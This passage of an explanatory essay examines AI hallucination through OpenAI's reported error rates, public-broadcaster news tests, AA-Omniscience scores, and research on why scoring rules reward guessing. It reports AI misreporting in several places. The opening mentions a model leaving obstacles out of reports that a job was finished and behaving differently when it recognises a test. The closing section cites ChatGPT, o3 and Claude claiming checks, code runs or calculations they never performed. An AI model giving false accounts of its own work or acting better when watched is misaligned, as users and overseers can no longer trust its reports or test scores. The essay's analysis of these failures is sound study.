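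Leaving out an obstacle differs from inventing a fact, but either way a user who reads that a job is finished ends up with a false belief. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate its honesty in use. This is a bigger worry for tests of deception than for SimpleQA, where recognising the test doesn't supply the answer.

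### Whether the errors declined steadily

OpenAI's figures suggest that errors declined overall, but with two reversals. On PersonQA and SimpleQA, o3 gave more wrong answers than o1, and GPT-5.1 was probably a little less accurate than GPT-5. Improvements followed both reversals, and the one from o3 to GPT-5 thinking was large on every factual test except SimpleQA.

The total reduction in errors is unknown. Most of the results since late 2025 are percentage reductions from one model to another. They cannot be multiplied together, because the baselines switch between fast models and reasoning models, and the prompts switch between ordinary, high-stakes and flagged conversations. For example, a 52.5% reduction on medical, legal and financial questions and a later 68% reduction on other prompts cannot be combined into an 85% reduction.

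In May 2025 OpenAI launched a public web page for results such as its models' hallucination rates, where it could have kept a consistent series. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* said the page should be regularly updated. The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include neither SimpleQA nor PersonQA, and PersonQA was already missing from that section for GPT-5. Replacing a test makes sense once every model does well on it, but GPT-5 thinking still got 40% of SimpleQA wrong. Without PersonQA results, readers of these cards can't tell whether any later model got back to o1's 16% on questions about people.

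The newer measures also provide little information about guessing. The published comparison for GPT-6 Astra shows fewer errors but not how often the model answered "I don't know".

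## Independent tests of assistants, 2025 and 2026

Two sets of outside tests help fill the gaps in OpenAI's own results. Public broadcasters had journalists judge how assistants with web access answered questions about the news. For its AA-Omniscience test, the company Artificial Analysis asks models thousands of hard factual questions without web access and records wrong answers and abstentions separately.

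### Questions about the news

The BBC ran the first news study in December 2024. It put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant issues in 51% of them and some issue in nine out of ten, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, at just above 40%.

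The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" A total of 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 to questions of local interest. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

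The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the cited source lacked. They counted an issue as significant if it materially affected the answer. An accuracy error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, while smaller errors counted only as "some issues". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least one issue of any size in 81%.

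The 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the commonest problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. The accuracy figure includes misquotation. The last column below leaves quotations out and is calculated from the counts in the report's appendix:

| Free version, May–June 2025 | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error |
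|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result and the fewest factual errors. Its sourcing alone explains its position, and without Gemini the 45% would have been about 34%. Anyone who took the headline figures as a ranking of truthfulness would have put the four assistants in the wrong order. (Gemini was worse with quotations. Of its 290 answers that contained one, 20% had a significant problem with it, compared with 12% for all four assistants.)

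A sourcing fault can be a missing link, a link that doesn't support the claim, or a claim about a source that nobody can check. The answer may still be true. Many Google AI Overviews were correct even though their links did not support every detail. In one case, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle.

ChatGPT also wrongly named Francis as the current pope, although he had died. Copilot made the same mistake for the Dutch broadcasters while adding, in the same reply, that Francis "died on April 21, 2025". Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of error. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. These errors differ from inventions and from jokes taken seriously because the statements had once been true. The assistants had retrieved or remembered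 facts without accounting for their dates.

The tests also found familiar kinds of failure. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented a satirical radio sketch as evidence, much as Google's search page had relied on The Onion about eating rocks. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to a trade union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere, and put the council's supposed statement under the heading "Key Quotes". Perplexity made up these quotations even though it had web access and the BBC had covered the strike.

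Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. The toll had changed repeatedly as rescuers worked, and assistants tended to mix articles from different days.

This is probably the outside test closest to ordinary use, at least for news. The questions came from real searches, nobody chose them for difficulty, and the broadcasters used each assistant's default settings. But the broadcasters began every question by asking the assistant to use their reporting where possible, which few people would do. Many of them also lifted their usual blocks on AI companies reading their websites for the test, so the assistants may have had better sources than usual.

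The broadcasters also have a stake in the results. They want AI companies to credit and link to their work, and they used the report to call for regulation. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies, but the journalists could still have judged all the assistants too harshly. The published method also included no human-written answers for comparison, so nobody knows how many significant issues the same journalists would have found in a colleague's quick summary.

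### From 51% to 37%

It would be a mistake to compare the BBC's 51% with the later 45%, because the second study added 17 countries and many languages. The EBU report makes a fairer comparison by using only the BBC's own answers, 362 from the first round and 237 from the second:

| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
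| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall of 14 percentage points in the top row is too large to be sampling error, but with samples of this size, the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be. So the BBC has good evidence that the answers improved within six months, but much weaker evidence that they became more accurate.

Two changes in method complicate even this comparison. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the broadcasters had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which would tend to exaggerate an improvement.

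The assistants also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and Copilot improved too, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so its results unsurprisingly changed little and don't compare successive models.

Over the same period the assistants almost stopped refusing to answer. The BBC recorded 13 refusals in its first round (12 from Gemini) and one in its second. Across all the broadcasters, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they gained live web search. NewsGuard also reported that the chatbots' rate of false information had nearly doubled.

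A lower refusal rate is good if the assistant can now find the answer. Gemini's errors in the BBC data fell sharply even though it had stopped refusing, so refusals can't explain the improvement. Problems arise when nobody knows the answer. A BBC journalist who reviewed one of Gemini's answers complained that it gave an explanation instead of a simple and accurate "we don't know". Gemini's responses to two broadcasters also included the false claim that no NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, and one response suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

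No second international round seems to have followed. EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when the organisation called in July 2026 for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of their news answers, the figures were still those of October 2025 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then, 10% of people were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. All the models behind the 45% figure are now well over a year old, so it describes the assistants of mid-2025, not those in use today.

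A smaller test from the summer of 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

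ChatGPT failed on this kind of question in 2023, when Schwartz asked it for cases supporting a false proposition. But the test compares chatbots with search engines rather than with earlier versions of themselves, so it doesn't measure how much they have improved. It also uses only thirty questions. Fact-checkers have usually written about much-discussed propaganda, which makes it easier to recognise as false than an obscure point of law.

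### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience tests a model's knowledge without web access, and whether the model recognises the limits of that knowledge. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions, each with a single short answer, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications and tried them on models from several companies to make sure they were hard. One example asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

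Before each question, the tester tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and explains that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades: accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the count:

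hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The results at launch in November 2025 show why all three are needed. GPT-5, for example, failed to give the correct answer to 61% of the questions. It gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, which is 49% of all questions. The same calculation gives the wrong-answer shares of the other models:

| Model, first version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
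|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 on this test, but also less than half as many wrong ones. Ranked by accuracy alone, GPT-5 would have tied for first with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Of the 36 models, 33 had a net score below zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and finished fourth.

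The models of 2025 did poorly on this test, but it is much harder than ordinary use. Its questions are meant for specialists, its makers kept those that were difficult for models, and most people now use assistants that can search the web. The results therefore do not show that GPT-5 gave false answers to half of what people asked it. The test is easier in one respect, because it tells models that no answer is better than a wrong one, and few users do this. A model that guesses so often after being told this probably guesses at least as often without the instruction.

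### Two ways to score 46

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1 on 27 October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new set has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones, according to the company's methodology page. Most models score lower on the new set because the easy questions were removed.

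Two of the leading models on the new version have almost the same net score but very different error rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68.4% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model. It gives wrong answers to 22.1% of all questions, which is 70.0% of those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answers only 48.3% correctly, but it gives wrong answers to just 2.2% of all questions, or 4.3% of those it doesn't get right.

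| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 46.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 46.1 |

Compared with Argon, Fable has about 20 more right answers in every hundred questions and about 20 more wrong ones. Since the score adds a point for one and subtracts a point for the other, the two differences cancel out. Fable could have got its result by giving all of Argon's answers and then guessing at 40 more questions, with a coin-flip's chance of being right each time. (The models' actual answers need not overlap like this.)

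Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Argon scores 44 and Fable 24. If it does only half as much harm, Fable scores 57 and Argon 47. The first weighting suits a lawyer looking for precedents, and the second suits someone trying to remember the name of a film, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds.

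When Fable gives a definite answer to one of these questions, it is wrong about one time in four, compared with about one time in 23 for Argon. For a user who can see only the answers, a definite answer from Argon is therefore much better evidence that something is true, although Argon gives no full answer half the time.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, lists a third model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, ahead of both. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. It is considerably more accurate than Argon and its hallucination rate is only a little higher, so a model can combine broad knowledge with a low hallucination rate. Voss's headline attributed a 4.2% hallucination rate to Carbon, but the results page lists 4% for Argon, so the headline probably named the wrong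 model.

Argon's error rate is now so low that mistakes in the answer key matter. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong and Argon gave the true answer each time, those questions would account for almost half of its apparent errors. The same flaw would hardly affect Fable's 22%. Version 1.1 corrected some faulty questions from the first version.

### OpenAI's models on the first version

The first version ran for almost a year, long enough to follow one company through several releases. Scores compiled from it imply these shares of wrong answers among all questions for OpenAI's models:

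| Model | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 19% |

Of these models, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 existed when Jackson and colleagues published their paper. It confirms the figure for GPT-5 and indirectly supports the one for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was one of three models with more right answers than wrong ones, and no model got more than 39% right, so it must have been wrong on fewer than 39% of the questions, at least ten percentage points below GPT-5. The three later figures lack such support and deserve more caution.

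If they are right, the errors fell by more than half in about a year, with one large reversal. GPT-5.2 gave about 13 more wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5.1. It is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge in the few weeks between the two releases, so it probably abstained less. That would match the change from o1 to o3 on OpenAI's test about people.

GPT-5.1 had done worse than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's simulated ChatGPT conversations, but this does not contradict its AA-Omniscience result. OpenAI counted false claims in answers to everyday requests, where abstaining is rarely called for. In AA-Omniscience, the questions cover facts the model often doesn't know, and the model is invited to abstain. GPT-5.1 seems to have been good at abstaining when invited to, without being more accurate elsewhere. Whether one of these models was "more honest" than the next therefore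 depends on the test.

The scores also come from different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5 at "high" and lists GPT-6 Astra at "max", which is a higher level. The free version of ChatGPT may not use either setting.

The grader also changed twice. A newer Gemini model replaced the original in the first half of 2026, after Google withdrew the older one. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the August change had little effect, because most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for many abilities. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the Index at the time. A ten-point change in a model's accuracy on the test could have moved the Index by only 0.8 points, so the announcement doesn't establish that the AA-Omniscience scores were stable.

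Artificial Analysis applied the new grader to all its published results, so figures copied from its website after that date would be consistent, but figures recorded at each launch would mix graders. Still, a change of grader is very unlikely to account for the drop from 37% to 19% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the answers are short, Artificial Analysis chose each grader for its agreement with human judgement, and the gap is very wide. OpenAI's own tests of Astra also suggest that the drop is real.

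### Anthropic and Google change places

When the test began, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributed Anthropic's lead to these low rates. It also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which puts Gemini's rate at 78% or above. A year later, two Google models have the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%, while Claude Fable 5.1 is at 70%.

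The change of questions can't easily explain this. Removing questions that a model always got right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could have shifted the rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to have shifted it this much and in opposite directions for two companies. Google's newest models seem to abstain far more readily than its older ones.

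The comparison is less clear for Anthropic, because Fable belongs to a new and more capable class of model and did not replace Claude 4.1 Opus. A comparison within the Opus line is fairer. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 at its highest setting, and its accuracy there can't be much above 66%, because it isn't among the top three for accuracy. It is therefore wrong on at most about 19% of the questions, clearly less than the 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus on an easier set. But its hallucination rate could be as high as about 57%, so these figures don't show whether the newer Opus guesses more or less than the old one did when it lacks the answer.

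Companies now have some incentive to reduce guessing, since the Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Argon earns 9.6 of the 15 available points and Fable 8.3, even though their net scores are level. However, the incentive is modest. Argon, released in September to selected users only, scored 23 points higher on the Index than Google's previous large model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the gains to "lower hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities", meaning skill at multi-step tasks. The lower hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, could have contributed at most five of those points.

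## Why models guess, and whether guessing is dishonest

Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, so guessing can't be a fixed property of language models, and much of it must depend on how developers train and test them. Kalai and colleagues offered an influential explanation in 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that a model first learns falsehoods by imitating text, and that ordinary tests then reward it for guessing.

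### Errors learned from correct text

The first half of the argument covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the developer trains it to behave as an assistant. It is a proof that the model will produce some false statements even if the text it learns from contains none.

The proof compares writing statements with the easier job of judging them. Take all the plausible statements a model could produce and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then make up a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts the statements whose probability is above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors) and rejects the rest. Call the share it misjudges err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for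 "is it valid", and call the share of errors among the statements it generates err. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid, minus two corrections. The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

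Both kinds of misjudgement lead the model to produce errors. If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a fairly high probability and will generate it at that rate. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability. Since all the probabilities must add up to 100%, the missing share must go to other statements. A small δ means that little of it goes to statements the model accepts, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

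If a model can't tell true from false at all on a subject, it gets half the quiz wrong, and the bound implies that almost everything it generates on that subject is false. An example is a birthday that never appeared in the training text, where one date is right and the other 364 are wrong.

Birthdays have no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help anyone predict the next. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

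Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts never appeared, even though a model could memorise a date from a single appearance. Alan Turing found that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be ones that the training text did not include, and the model can only guess them.

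The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term is also about half a point. The 20% therefore becomes 19% if δ is zero. The result already allows for text that contains "I don't know". A model that imitates the text will still answer about as often as the text's writers did, and they knew the birthdays they wrote down.

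The theory fits the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about whom little can have been written, better than it fits invented references. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors and journals mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Important court decisions may also appear many times, since later rulings cite them. In Steven Schwartz's case, there may also have been no real precedents to memorise.

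A better model can also avoid some errors without learning any new facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered in ten attempts that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Models receive text in chunks such as "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, got the answer right by spelling the word out first.

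### Why a guess pays

Developers have reduced such errors a good deal in the later stages of training. According to the second half of the argument, some remain because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess earns more on average than admitting ignorance, as long as it has some chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will get about one right and 364 wrong, and a leaderboard that reports only accuracy will rank it above a model that admitted ignorance every time.

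Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

An experiment in the Nature version shows how misleading accuracy scores can be. As in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 mini scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA while declining more than half of the questions. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5 mini's lower score had therefore come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge. That instruction alone raised GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from 21% to 77% of all questions.

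This argument about incentives doesn't prove that test scores caused any particular model to guess. Tests influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. This could plausibly explain why o3 answered many questions that o1 had declined, but OpenAI never published a cause.

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

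p − L(1 − p)

This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above some threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L, which gives a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving at that threshold, but not at 90%:

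| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of an answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in Indian university entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to the 50% row. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, not only in specialised tests of hallucination.

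Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution depends on the question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while one about how many people a lift can carry could kill somebody. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model can lose points for being too cautious or too bold under a rule it wasn't given.

### Telling models the rules

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt helped, raising GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their average scores were below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

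Newer models can do better than this. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, so it would score well above zero even with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer. However, that test uses different questions and instructs models to answer only if they are confident.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) studied the remedy in much smaller models with publicly available weights. The main experiment covered four model families, each at three stages of training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

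But the models didn't abstain more often when the rule set a higher threshold, though they should have. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. In the worst case, this inconsistency affected 40% of the questions.

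The models largely ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037.

A model can therefore abstain often because of how a prompt is worded, rather than because it has estimated its uncertainty. AA-Omniscience results also call for caution, since the prompt invites models to abstain. The wording is unlikely to explain Argon's result, because a model that declined questions indiscriminately would not be so reliable when it gave a definite answer.

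Small models may be able to learn the rule with the right training, but the evidence is mixed. When Moon trained one on examples with two thresholds, it did not follow other thresholds consistently. With four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon specified beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adapt to whatever target the prompt states. An earlier method by another group had failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

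### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for what determines whether it answers a question. The researchers identified "features", patterns of activity in the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

Researchers found that the model declined to answer by default, because a group of features pushed it towards replying that it had too little information. If the question was about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed that default and the model answered. Nothing suppressed it for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, so the model declined. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features and asked about Batkin, the model replied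 fairly consistently that he played chess.

Sometimes this happens without any interference. A familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer even when the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when they asked the same question about a less famous researcher. Weakening the familiarity features enough made it decline for Karpathy too.

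This is good evidence for a mechanism in one model, because when the researchers changed the features, the answers changed too. But the account is incomplete: the researchers had to push the features much harder than normal to get clear effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. These examples also don't show what share of hallucinations begins this way.

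If OpenAI's model worked similarly, the mechanism could explain ChatGPT's false story about Mark Walters, whose name was probably familiar. It doesn't fit the story about Holmen, whose name should have been unfamiliar. A default that works well in one company's model may be weak or absent in another's.

A model can learn more and still guess as much as before, perhaps because recognising a subject is easier than determining whether one can answer a particular question about it. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to determine whether it has enough.

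### What models can tell about their own errors

GPT-4 was an early example of a model losing calibration in later training. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report that shows the change on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. The match was clearly worse after the reinforcement learning that helped turn it into a chat assistant.

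This calibration is about a model's confidence in its answers, whereas δ in the earlier formula is about how well the model imitates its training text. A model that declines every question about obscure birthdays no longer imitates that text, so its δ is large, but its confidence may still be accurate. Unlike inaccurate confidence, which is a fault, a large δ can be a sign that training has worked.

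In a talk, Santosh Vempala, who worked on the paper with Kalai and colleagues, blamed later training for "destroying calibration", according to the organisers' summary. That may be too strong. Moon cites earlier research in which models looked badly calibrated after such training until the researchers adjusted a single setting that made all the probabilities less extreme. Those models' probabilities still separated better answers from worse ones, but had become too high for all of them.

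Recent results also show a tendency towards overconfidence. In the models Moon tested, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points higher after training on people's preferences between answers. Moon compared published stages of training, so other differences between the stages may have contributed. Moon also notes that other recent work has found later training can make a model's confidence either more or less useful. Kalai and colleagues report that in 2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

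Good calibration alone wouldn't stop a model from hallucinating. A model that gave only wrong answers, and internally assigned each a confidence of 0%, would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would still receive only false answers. In practice, calibration helps users only if the model's uncertainty affects the answers it gives.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of using those doubts. They had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it knows but varies its guesses, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Kalai's birthday. The wrong-answer shares below are calculated from the published scores:

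| Model, SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. The models had not been told about any penalty. Information that could have prevented many of the errors was therefore available, but the models' ordinary answers did not reflect it. The check misses mistakes that a model repeats, a limitation that Müller and colleagues note for all methods based on consistency.

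The small models in Moon's study also made little use of their own estimates, given when asked separately, of how likely their answers were to be right. They answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence exceeded the threshold than when it fell short. With a stricter, rule-based grader, Moon could not detect even that difference.

### Mistaken or misleading

A liar, by the usual definition, says something he believes is false and wants the listener to believe it. Most hallucinations aren't lies by that definition. When a model makes up a stranger's birthday, it has no other date stored that contradicts its answer. It is much like a person who misremembers a date in good faith, except that the model may never have learned the date.

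The philosophers who reject the word "hallucination" because models are indifferent to the truth would presumably object to "mistaken" as well. Anthropic found something like this indifference in one of its own models and called it "bullshitting," the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model.

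A guess can be called dishonest because a plain answer implies that the speaker has some reason for it. If someone asked for a birthday replies "30 September" but picked the date at random, they have misled the listener, even if the date turns out to be right. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, just as a fuel gauge stuck at "full" misleads the driver without intending to.

On this view, a model misled the user if it had a usable signal of its own doubt and still made the claim without qualification. It was simply wrong if it had no such signal because it had learned an error from its training text as firmly as any fact. The consistency check suggests that GPT-5 had a usable signal for roughly two-thirds of its wrong answers on SimpleQA.

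But the check needs a second answer and a comparison, so the signal was available to whoever ran the model, but perhaps not to the model while it was writing the first answer. In that case, it seems fairer to accuse the company of misleading people than to accuse the model, since the company could run the check or train the model to express its doubts.

Whether a guess misleads also depends on the request. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini never to abstain, it got 77% of the questions wrong, but anyone who gives that instruction knows that some answers will be guesses. o4-mini was wrong just as often without being asked to guess. Its users had no such warning, so a wrong answer that would be an honest attempt from GPT-5 mini would be misleading from o4-mini.

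A model that is unsure can still answer without lying or guessing. If it knew that Kalai's birthday was in autumn, "sometime in autumn" would be a better answer than a made-up date. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four replies to a question about the result of trade talks. A model could invent a tariff cut of 15%, say that two countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome, say only that it has no information about the outcome, or claim to be unsure about every aspect of the talks. If the model knows that the talks took place, the last reply is also false, because it overstates the model's doubt.

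False reports about a model's own actions are harder to excuse than getting someone's birthday wrong. ChatGPT told Schwartz that it had double-checked a court decision, and o3 claimed to have run code without having a tool to do so. A rare fact missing from the training text can't explain either error. These errors don't prove an intention to deceive, but users have even less reason to expect a model to guess when it reports what it has just done.

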